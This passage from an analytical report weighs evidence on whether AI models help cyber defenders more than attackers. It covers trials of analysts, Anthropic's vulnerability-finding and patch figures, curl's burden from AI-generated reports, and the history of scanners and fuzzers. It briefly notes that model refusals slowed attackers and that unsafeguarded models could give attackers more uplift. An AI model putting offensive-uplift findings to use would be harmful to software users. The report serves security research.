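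The evidence on developers who repair flaws comes only from a pilot study. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) gave eight PhD students four pieces of vulnerable Python code each. Each student worked on two with help from GPT-4o mini and two without, so the researchers could compare the same person's results with and without the model. Students could run a visible set of tests as often as they liked, but a hidden set checked for other ways of exploiting the same flaw. The researchers call a patch a "fake fix" if it passes the functional tests but fails a security test.

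The researchers expected GPT-4o mini to speed up repair and lead to more fake fixes. Average repair time fell slightly with the model, from 15.6 minutes to 13.8, but both fake fixes came from students working without it. Sixteen patches per condition are far too few to settle either question, and GPT-4o mini is weak by current standards. The planned main study will have 60 freelance developers and a choice of three models.

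Other studies observe analysts at work without a control group. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) does this with an AI agent in a working operations centre. In a ten-month study by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire asked GPT-4 3,090 questions. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* reports that they used it to interpret alerts, polish reports and analyse code, but made judgement calls themselves. Each analyst asked an average of about seven questions a month, so even if every answer saved ten minutes, each would have saved just over an hour a month.

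The largest reported gain comes from another Microsoft trial. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails. One group had no help, a second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a third received the emails in the agent's preferred order without being told why.

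In Microsoft's product, the agent closes the emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts see only the rest. Bono calculated that analysts working this way would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without the agent. About 83% of the gain came from having fewer emails to read, so the figure mostly measures automation and only partly measures better human judgement.

The figure of 6.5 also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the trial's 93 emails, but only 11 of those were malicious. In Microsoft's larger internal tests, the agent's precision and recall were about 80%. At those rates, the gain is 5.0 with the trial's real share of malicious emails, and 3.1 if a fifth of reported emails are malicious.

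The table compares the main results on defenders' performance. Most of the intervals are approximations calculated from published p-values, standard errors or counts.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | 147 professionals | Score out of 15 | +0.67 | 0.03 to 1.31 |
| Edelman and colleagues | 149 novices | Score out of 15 | +2.52 | 0.8 to 4.3, or narrower |
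| Bono and colleagues | 177 organisations | Time to resolve incidents, month three | −30% | −51% to 0% |
| Kramer and colleagues | 15 analysts | Time to write a summary | −60 seconds | −153 to +33 |
| Biolo and colleagues | 8 students | Patches passing all security tests | +6 points | −28 to +41 |
| Bono | 108 analysts | Recall, agent with no errors | +13 points | 0 to 26 |
| Bono | 108 analysts | Recall, agent 80% accurate | −4 points | −16 to +8 |

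The results for speed are mostly favourable, but only the novices showed a large and clear gain in accuracy. In the phishing trial, an agent with realistic accuracy made analysts about five times as productive, but it may have made them slightly worse at catching any given attack.

### When the assistant is wrong

Over-reliance happens when people accept an assistant's mistakes that they would have caught on their own. The phishing agent had made no mistakes on the trial's emails, so Bono planted some. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged harmless, with a plausible reason attached. Analysts who saw this verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent (p = 0.001). The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 12 to 46 percentage points.

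The analysts had some reason to trust the agent. Bono had told them, correctly, that about 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were right. Seeing those verdicts also helped them clear harmless emails. They cleared 86% of these, compared with 65% for the control group. In 1,000 reported emails, with the same share of malicious emails as in the trial and an agent that is 80% accurate, these differences would mean about 7 more missed attacks and 180 fewer false alarms. A company could reasonably accept or refuse that trade, depending on how much damage a missed attack would do.

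Bono argues that analysts shouldn't review the emails the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with it. His own figures suggest that this review would catch malicious emails the agent missed, even if analysts trust the agent too much. If the agent flags 80 out of 100 malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, they catch about 70. If they also read the emails it cleared, they would catch 54% of the other 20, or about 11 more.

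At Google, reviewers found factual inaccuracies, including steps that nobody had taken, in 42% of the comparisons involving summaries that the model wrote alone. Analysts who edited the model's drafts reported correcting errors at least "somewhat" in 33 of 75 cases. One analyst told Kramer and colleagues that when a draft contains made-up details, checking it takes longer than writing from scratch.

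Users are also poor judges of how much an assistant helps them. The novices in Microsoft's trial estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 38 minutes, but the control group took only 5 minutes longer than they did. Some of the control group gave up early, so that difference understates the saving, but a survey of satisfied users still can't replace a trial.

### RAND's trial of attackers

The closest offensive counterpart is a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a US research organisation. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026 (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). The challenges formed three complete attack chains. Some participants were novices and others had technical skills. Half of the participants had access to AI models, including GPT-5,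 Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The models made little measurable difference to whether people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants than without it, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. If half of the participants were novices, the novice groups with and without AI had about 39 people each, and the margin of error on the difference between them could be as large as 22 points. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

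Novices gained more on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. Refusals hindered the people with AI, half of whom had a request turned down at least once. An attacker using a model without such safeguards might gain more.

The result was soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while people in the original trial had up to eight hours. It was given simple instructions, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. The retest had no human control group, so it measured the agent's capability rather than how much it helps people, but a novice who can install Claude Code would presumably now gain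 far more than 18 points on these challenges. Security Copilot's results from 2023 and 2024 are probably at least as outdated as a guide to how much current models help defenders.

### Comparing the two sides

No published trial appears to have measured uplift in both attack and defence with the same model, participants and kind of score. Sperisen and colleagues themselves warn that testing only offence leaves out the uplift to defenders.

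Microsoft found significant gains for defenders and RAND found mostly insignificant ones for attackers, but this is weak evidence that AI helps defenders more, because the tasks explain much of the difference. Edelman and colleagues scored single steps in an investigation that somebody had already opened, while RAND's main measure was whether people completed an entire attack. On early steps, RAND found that AI gave novices some help too. Nobody has tested defenders on an equivalent complete task, in which they would have to notice an intruder, investigate, remove the intruder and restore the network.

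A paired trial would need many more people. To detect a 10-percentage-point difference in uplift between attackers and defenders, researchers would need four groups of about 780 people (attackers and defenders, with and without the model), or over 3,100 in total. They could reduce this number by having each person do both jobs, but defenders who had just attacked a system would know where to look.

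Teams in NeuroGrid, a three-day online contest in November 2025, faced 36 challenges in nine security domains, including secure coding and forensics. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the organiser's account, compares 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams. On average, the AI teams were 3.2 times as likely to solve a challenge. The ratio fell to 2.84 among the top quarter of teams, 2.3 among the top tenth and 1.69 among the top 5%.

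Hack The Box's headline figure depends partly on how it averaged the results. It calculated the ratio of solve rates for each challenge, then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. In a hypothetical case with two challenges, both groups solve one 50% of the time, while AI teams solve the other 4% of the time and human teams 1%. The ratios are 1 and 4, so the average is 2.5, even though AI teams solve only about 6% more challenges overall. In the actual results, among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7.

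Nobody assigned teams to use AI in the contest, although Hack The Box calls it a controlled comparison. A team that sets up an AI agent for a hacking contest is probably keener or more experienced than a typical entrant. Of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge, 54% solved none. The smaller gap among stronger teams fits Microsoft's finding that novices gained more accuracy than professionals, but it could also arise because the human-only group contained more casual entrants. If the top 5% means the top 5% of each group, the elite result for AI is based on only six teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

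Accounts of speed also conflict. Hack The Box says AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved something. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports they were slightly slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams. Hack The Box sells security training and recommends more of it in the same document, so it has an interest in how companies interpret these results.

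NeuroGrid provides little evidence about defence because, as Help Net Security notes, its challenges were offensive tasks. AI teams had their largest advantage in secure coding (5.15 times) and their smallest in forensics (1.68 times), the two domains that sound closest to a defender's job. Each domain had only four challenges on average, so a different choice of challenges could have changed either figure considerably.

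## How many AI-found vulnerabilities end up fixed?

Trials of human defenders use staged tasks, but there are also records of the vulnerabilities that AI models find in real software. A finding protects users only after someone confirms and reports it, the maintainers accept and patch it, and users install the patch. Any of these steps can fail to happen, so a company can accurately announce a very large number of findings and very few fixes.

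One of the most detailed public records comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which includes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. By 22 May 2026, the scan had produced 23,019 candidates, which are possible vulnerabilities that may not have been checked. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) and a mailing-list post archived by Openwall (2026) record the other totals from that day. Anthropic (2026) has since updated these totals on a public dashboard that also covers its other Claude models.

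| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The table doesn't show how many reports maintainers accepted or how many users installed the patches, because the dashboard doesn't count either. The dashboard lists 3,635 reports as "acknowledged", but this means only that a maintainer replied.

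Also, not every row is a subset of the row above it. Outside security firms check many of the candidates before Anthropic reports them, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. The firms had also confirmed thousands of findings that Anthropic had not yet reported, which Anthropic attributes to limited capacity.

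### How the denominator changes the verdict

The 629 patches are 1.7% of the candidates and 12.4% of the reported findings. The 1.7% mostly reflects how slowly people can check and report what the models find. It is a poor measure of how maintainers respond, because they can't fix a flaw nobody has told them about. The 12.4% is closer to a fix rate, but the reported findings include some that maintainers had received only days earlier.

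In May, Anthropic reported that reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 candidate vulnerabilities that the model rated high or critical in severity. The reviewers judged 90.6% of those checked to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and that severe. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 candidates to predict nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities, which is reasonable only if the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones.

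By November the confirmation rate had risen to 94.2% of 6,376 reviewed findings. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer won't fix. The rate is therefore evidence that the models rarely report bugs that don't exist, but weaker evidence that maintainers will agree a finding matters.

Outside firms agreed with Claude's severity ratings more often than maintainers did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The outside firms gave the same rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases. Some of that agreement probably comes from selection. Anthropic prioritizes reporting severe flaws, so a finding that a firm has downgraded is less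 likely to be among the 1,868.

### Reports that are still waiting

An unfixed flaw shouldn't yet count as a failure if it was reported recently, because maintainers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. In an invented example, maintainers receive reports of 100 flaws on the first of each month, starting in January, and fix each one three months later. By 2 April they have received 400 reports and fixed 100 flaws, so their fix rate appears to be 25% even though they eventually fix every flaw.

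Anthropic gave this as one of three reasons for the low number of patches in May. The others were that Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release without an advisory, and that maintainers are overloaded, with some asking it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also said that high and critical bugs took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only bugs already patched, it is too low, because it leaves out the slower cases that were still unpatched.

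A better measure would follow the reports from each month and show what share maintainers had fixed after 90 days. The published totals give only a rough upper limit on that share. By 2 November, the 1,596 findings that Anthropic had reported by 22 May were all at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches were for these findings, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them, and some of the patches must have been for later reports.

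This limit is approximate. Anthropic removed many duplicates from its totals in November, so the early group probably contained fewer than 1,596 distinct flaws, and the patch count may miss some fixes. Still, most of the early reports were probably unfixed after more than five months, which the 90-day window can't explain.

The number of unreported candidates has also grown, from about 21,400 in May to 32,900 in November. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidates at its pace until then. Many of them may be false or duplicates, but attackers and others can find the real ones before Anthropic reports them.

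By September, Garrity had counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and the security firm AISLE had reported and fixed an OpenSSL flaw before Anthropic's report arrived. Claude gave defenders no uplift on those flaws, however good its analysis was.

### Can outsiders check the numbers?

Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a seller of vulnerability data, has compared Anthropic's claims with Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. When Garrity read it in September, it had 2,736 entries, out of 26,153 candidates.

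| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 202 |
| Reported, not confirmed as fixed | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

Fixed findings made up 0.8% of all candidates and 8.8% of those either fixed or awaiting a fix. Garrity argues that the confirmation rate, which Anthropic then put at 91.4%, is doubtful because the ledger has more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a withdrawn finding is not necessarily false. Anthropic also withdraws an entry if the flaw was already known or if an edit to the details created a new entry.

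The dashboard listed 421 patched findings at the time, more than twice as many as the ledger, and this discrepancy is harder to dismiss. Delays may explain part of it, since Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details and had updated the ledger in bulk only twice.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, objects that outsiders have to take too much on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote in June that there was "something fishy about the data" because almost none of the flaws had patches, and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic had already said in its May report that it was withholding details of unpatched flaws because releasing them would put users at risk. Schneier also claimed in his post that Mythos was no better than other models, and a reader replied that he couldn't know this without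 the data.

The ledger addresses part of the objection. For each entry, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters that a program calculates from the full description of the finding. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but changing even one character of the description would change the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text has not changed.

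Publishing a hash stops Anthropic from quietly rewriting the finding afterwards. It doesn't show that the finding is real, which outsiders can judge only once they have the details. The ledger had only 7,349 entries in November, so most of the 37,966 candidates had no hash. Schneier is right that outsiders have to trust Anthropic for the headline total, but the number of patches is easier to check because the fixes and many of the advisories are public.

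### What the reports did to curl

curl is a tool and library for transferring data, with more than twenty billion installations and a small team of maintainers. It ran a bug bounty from 2019, which had uncovered 81 real vulnerabilities by July 2025 and paid out over $90,000. By then, as Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, reported, about 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop", worthless reports written by a model. Only about 5% of all submissions described a genuine vulnerability.

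Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, tried several ways to reduce bad reports. According to LWN, a Linux news site, he first required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people who used AI, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked a little better. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reported that seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026. Stenberg ended the bounty to remove the incentive for bad reports.

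The reports soon became much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share describing a real vulnerability at 15–16%, as high as before the AI slop began, although nearly every report now involved AI. Ending the bounty may have helped, but AI models were also improving, and we can't tell from curl's experience how much each contributed.

Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that tools from AISLE and Zeropath, along with OpenAI's Codex Security, led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those fixes were for vulnerabilities. He doesn't break the total down by tool or give the number of reports, so researchers can't calculate an acceptance rate for Codex Security from his figures. To compare it fairly with Anthropic's models or Google's Big Sleep, they would need to know how many reports each submitted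 and how many maintainers accepted, preferably on the same software.

A Mythos scan of curl in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives that described documented behaviour, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with very few false positives. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he acknowledged that earlier AI tools had already found the easier flaws.

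That verdict now looks too harsh on Anthropic's tools. On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher using its new OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects, reported the first curl vulnerability rated high severity since October 2023. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and released a fix on 14 October.

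In November the same service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's findings, 91% were real problems and 11% were vulnerabilities. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the second figure. The scanner also proposed patches for many of the findings. A few were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to work out the fix. The patch for the completely wrong finding would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

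By then the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg, as many as the bounty had uncovered in about six years. The rise shows that AI-assisted searching now finds real flaws at a much higher rate, even in heavily tested software. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that one of the 18 vulnerabilities curl fixed in its June release had been in the code for 25 years.

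### The cost of checking reports

For maintainers, the cost of a bug-finding tool depends on how long each report takes to check and how many reports are wrong. If a report takes *h* hours to check and a share *p* of reports describe a real vulnerability, the team has to check 1/*p* reports to find one. The total time per vulnerability is

*h* / *p* hours, of which *h*(1 − *p*) / *p* go on the other reports.

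With an invented figure of two hours per report, curl's published rates give the following costs.

| Reports to curl | Share that were vulnerabilities | Reports per vulnerability | Hours per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 5% | 20 | 40 |
| Spring 2026 | about 15.5% | 6.5 | 13 |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 20% (1 of 5) | 5 | 10 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 11% (5 of 45) | 9 | 18 |

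A tool is a net burden if checking its reports takes longer than finding equally serious flaws another way. Suppose curl's developers could find a similar vulnerability in 30 hours without the tool. The tool then breaks even when the hours of checking per real vulnerability, 2 / *p*, equal 30, which happens when about 6.7% of its reports are right. The reports from early 2025 would fall below this rate and the later ones above it.

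This calculation understates the OSS Scanner's usefulness because it gives no credit for reports of ordinary bugs, which Stenberg also values. If all 41 real problems are counted, the time spent on each falls to about 2.2 hours. But many of the bugs are so unlikely to affect anyone that he is considering leaving the programme if the findings stay this minor.

Accurate reports can also overwhelm a team if there are enough of them. In mid-2025, curl received about two reports a week. In one week of April 2026, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, counted seven, and the team confirmed one of them. If a confirmed vulnerability takes another ten hours to patch and document (again an invented figure), the weekly work rises from about 5 hours to 24, even though the reports are almost three times as likely to be right. A team with only 20 hours a week would fall behind by roughly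 one report a week, or about 60 a year.

By late May, curl was receiving more than one vulnerability report a day, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, described spending almost all his time on them. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July to rest and work on other things. Since 26 October, they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that volunteers can help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws before users have a fix.

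Whoever runs the model can do some of this work. Security firms check Anthropic's findings and filter out most of the false ones before maintainers see them, except when Anthropic reports directly to maintainers. Stenberg says AI-assisted reports now usually include good code for reproducing the flaw, which speeds up checking, but their hundreds of repetitive lines slow it down.

### Who fixes the flaw, and who installs the fix

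Organisations fix vulnerabilities faster when they run the model on their own code. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool on their own software patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic doesn't say how many candidates the companies had to check, so neither figure gives a fix rate. But the figures suggest that a shortage of maintainers contributes at least as much to the low fix rate in open-source projects as the quality of the findings does.

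The figures for other important projects are only partial. Anthropic's November list of published vulnerabilities has two in the Linux kernel and one in OpenSSL, but it leaves out findings whose details are still secret. OpenAI's figure of 304 critical Linux findings is the number the company sent, not the number the kernel's maintainers accepted.

Installing a fix can be difficult too. Stenberg (2026) describes a meeting with a large US power infrastructure company whose scanner had flagged several known vulnerabilities in an outdated copy of curl's library on a Windows system. The company asked the curl team to update the file, but the team couldn't, because another application had installed its own version and only that application's developer could safely replace it. The curl project had already fixed the flaws, so a count of patches would include them, but the company was still running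 the vulnerable code.

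## Did earlier bug-finding tools favour defenders?

Security researchers have argued for at least thirty years over whether tools that find weaknesses in software help attackers or defenders more. Some of these tools are now old enough to have a track record, and people writing about AI have begun to cite it.

### SATAN and Metasploit

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned computers over a network for known security problems. Their announcement, *What SATAN Is* (1995), says that the program reported each problem without exploiting it and included a tutorial on fixing it. Critics feared that it would turn amateurs into effective intruders. *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (Brown, 1995) quotes an industry newspaper that likened the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics,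 fired him over his plan to release it.

Defenders had time to prepare for SATAN's release. The CERT Coordination Center's advisory *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995) gave the results of a review of a test version two days beforehand. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *SATAN program may wreak havoc on Internet* (1995) reports that administrators at the University of Pennsylvania planned to scan their own network on the morning of the release, a few hours ahead of everyone else. Users downloaded tens of thousands of copies in two days, but Time's *The Devil in the Network* reported no wave of attacks by the end of the week. Bill Cheswick, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, told the magazine that "the bad guys" already had such tools and that defenders found them much harder to get.

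This is weak evidence that SATAN favoured defenders. A few days is a short period, *Time* gives no count of intrusions, and the alarm may have prompted administrators to fix their systems. SATAN may not have helped either side much, because Brown points out that all the flaws it looked for were already public, and *Summary* (1995), a mailing-list thread from that March, mentions a rival scanner that had been on the internet for two years.

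Metasploit, a free collection of working exploits that became popular in the 2000s, raised a more serious worry because it let users exploit flaws as well as find them. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a 2026 commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan, describes similar fears about Metasploit and two other tools, sqlmap and Burp Suite. Tuncdogan writes that attackers used them, but serious defenders also used them to test their own systems, and hacking still took skill.

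Tuncdogan gives no figures for either side, and older research suggests that exploit tools increase attacks. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* cites Browne and colleagues, who found relatively few intrusions when only a description of a flaw was public, and dramatically more once tools to exploit it were available. Metasploit could have increased attacks in this way and also helped the defenders who tested with it, but how the two effects compare is unknown.

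### Fuzzers and static analysers

SATAN and Metasploit dealt mostly with known flaws, but fuzzers find new ones, which makes them a closer precedent for AI. A coverage-guided fuzzer doesn't just watch for crashes but also keeps track of which parts of the code each input reaches:

1. The fuzzer takes a sample input, such as a valid image file, and alters it at random.
2. It runs the program on the altered file and records which branches of the code the program took.
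3. If the file reached code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for more changes.
4. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the file so that developers can reproduce the crash.

The third step greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. Suppose a program checks the first four bytes of a file one at a time and crashes only if all four have particular values. Guessing all four at random would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average (256⁴). A fuzzer that keeps each file with one more correct byte would need about a thousand (4 × 256), if it always alters the right byte.

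Google has run fuzzers on open-source software since 2016 through a free service called OSS-Fuzz. By May 2025, according to Google, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. That averages roughly 130 vulnerabilities a month. Between May and November 2026, maintainers patched about 100 vulnerabilities a month that Anthropic's models had found. The two sets may differ in severity, but AI scanning has not yet led to far more fixes a month than OSS-Fuzz.

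Google's totals don't show how long maintainers took to fix the flaws, but early detection may matter more to defenders. Google (2017) reported that OSS-Fuzz often caught bugs just hours after a developer introduced them, which made the bugs less likely to affect users.

A fuzzer finds flaws only in code that its harness exercises. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives the example of Exiv2, an image library in which researchers were still finding new vulnerabilities after more than three years of fuzzing by OSS-Fuzz. AI has already helped with this problem. The Hacker News (2024) reports that harnesses written by a language model exposed an OpenSSL flaw that had probably been there for two decades, and that Google thought the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists 62 vulnerabilities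 in 26 projects, most of which came from auditing OSS-Fuzz harnesses.

Static analysers, such as Coverity, examine code without running it. They can check code that no test reaches, but they often can't tell whether a dangerous situation could arise. An analyser might warn that a function could divide by zero even though the program always checks for zero before calling it. A developer then has to trace every call to dismiss the warning. A fuzzer's report is easier to trust because it includes an input that crashes the program.

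Kilian and Ingram (2026), who work for Google, write in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz has a near-zero false-positive rate, while purely AI-driven scanners often have a high one. This contrast may already be out of date for the best scanners, since only 4 of the 45 findings that Anthropic's service sent to curl in November were false positives. Google now combines the two approaches. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has been able to attach an AI-written patch to its reports of memory errors in C and C++ programs, and during the trial phase Google's engineers review each patch before sending it.

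### Does fixing bugs use them up?

Finding and fixing a vulnerability protects users only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. Fixing 100 vulnerabilities barely hinders an attacker searching at random if the program has 10,000, but leaves only 20 to find if it has 120. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that modern software in use always has more vulnerabilities to find. Fixing some of them can still protect users if attackers and defenders tend to find the same ones.

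In 2004 Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, questioned whether publishing vulnerabilities was worthwhile at all. Disclosing a flaw lets criminals attack people who haven't installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks *C*ₚᵤᵦ. If the finder keeps quiet, there is no cost unless a criminal rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability *p*. The criminal then uses it secretly for a while, at a cost of *C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ, before it becomes public anyway. Disclosure therefore reduces harm only if

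*p*(*C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ + *C*ₚᵤᵦ) > *C*ₚᵤᵦ.

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, *p* has to exceed 80%. Rescorla argues that even if criminals eventually find every flaw, keeping quiet at least postpones the harm. With a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by a criminal does about 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher. He thinks this is unlikely, but it seems quite possible when secret attacks target governments or banks.

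To estimate *p*, Rescorla looked for signs that vulnerabilities were running out in four operating systems. Two years later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* did the same for OpenBSD, whose developers have long made security a priority, and reached the opposite conclusion.

| | Rescorla | Ozment and Schechter |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0, Red Hat Linux 7.0 | OpenBSD, code present at version 2.3 |
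| Vulnerabilities | 39 to 111 per system | 87 |
| Trend in discoveries | No clear decline | 58 in the first half of the period, 28 in the second |
| Time to find half | 2.5 or 3.5 years at best (the paper gives both) | At least 2.6 years |

Ozment and Schechter attribute the disagreement partly to Rescorla's data, which often omitted older affected versions and so made flaws look newer than they were. But Rescorla had pointed out that this error would exaggerate any decline, so it would not explain why he found none. Likelier explanations are that OpenBSD's developers were unusually careful and that Ozment and Schechter had more precise dates, which would make a real trend easier to detect. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and found that both became less vulnerable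 with time.

None of this shows how many flaws remain, because the number of discoveries also depends on how hard people look. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they had no measure of effort. They used a model to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the vulnerabilities in OpenBSD's original code, which would leave about 42. But such an estimate assumes that people keep searching in much the same way, and a new kind of tool can greatly change how they search, as the surge in discoveries at curl shows.

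### How often two people find the same bug

If attackers and defenders rarely find the same vulnerabilities, fixing the ones defenders find does little good, even when few vulnerabilities exist. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and counted how many a second, independent party had also reported. They compared their rates with an earlier rate from Ozment, who counted Microsoft security bulletins that credited more than one finder.

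| Vulnerabilities | Share that more than one party found |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002–2004 (Ozment) | Just under 8% |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |
| All software in the 2017 study | 12.7% |

The rates depend on the counting rules. Herr and colleagues' first version, published three months before the revision, gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. It had included duplicates generated by Google's own fuzzing system and repeat reports by the same person. It also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government had kept secret might account for up to a third of zero-days detected in use each year, a claim the revision dropped.

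A RAND study published the same year suggests much less overlap. According to Tuncdogan, it found that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. If exploits fail at a steady rate, that means about 1.2% stop working each month for any reason, including ordinary code changes. In Chrome, by contrast, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so a second party found over 6% of the vulnerabilities within that month.

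The studies measured different things. RAND's figure depends on how long an exploit keeps working, and an exploit can keep working after a second person finds the flaw if that person also keeps it secret. The figure therefore understates how often two people find the same flaw. Herr and colleagues counted reports to developers, many from people hunting for the same rewards, who probably tend to find the same easy flaws. Their paper points out that an intelligence agency can combine several awkward flaws into one exploit, while a less capable group has to wait for a flaw that works by itself. Bounty hunters may therefore find the same flaws as each other more often than a company and a foreign intelligence service do.

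Either way, the overlap looks small. In the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, where each side finds a flaw with probability 0.3, the attacker had a 97% chance of finding at least one. If defenders had already fixed 12.7% of the attacker's finds, that chance would fall only to 95%. With Android's figure of 21.9%, it would fall to 93%. This calculation is rough because developers soon fix a reported flaw, after which nobody can rediscover it. Two people running the same AI model might also overlap much more than two people working by hand.

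### The rising cost of each discovery

Computing power also changes the overlap. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs, then rescaled the recorded times to simulate having more machines. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. Finding more bugs in the same time required multiplying the number of machines for each additional bug. If each new bug takes twice as many machines, ten new bugs take 1,024 times as many.

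Böhme and Falk illustrate this with a hypothetical case. Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so it runs 2.5 million for a month and fixes the five critical bugs they find. An attacker with 250 million machines would then find at most five more. They estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding even one. That looks too low by their own rule, because five bugs for a hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 per doubling, which would put the chance nearer 50%. Even so, the attacker would have to pay for twice Google's computing power.

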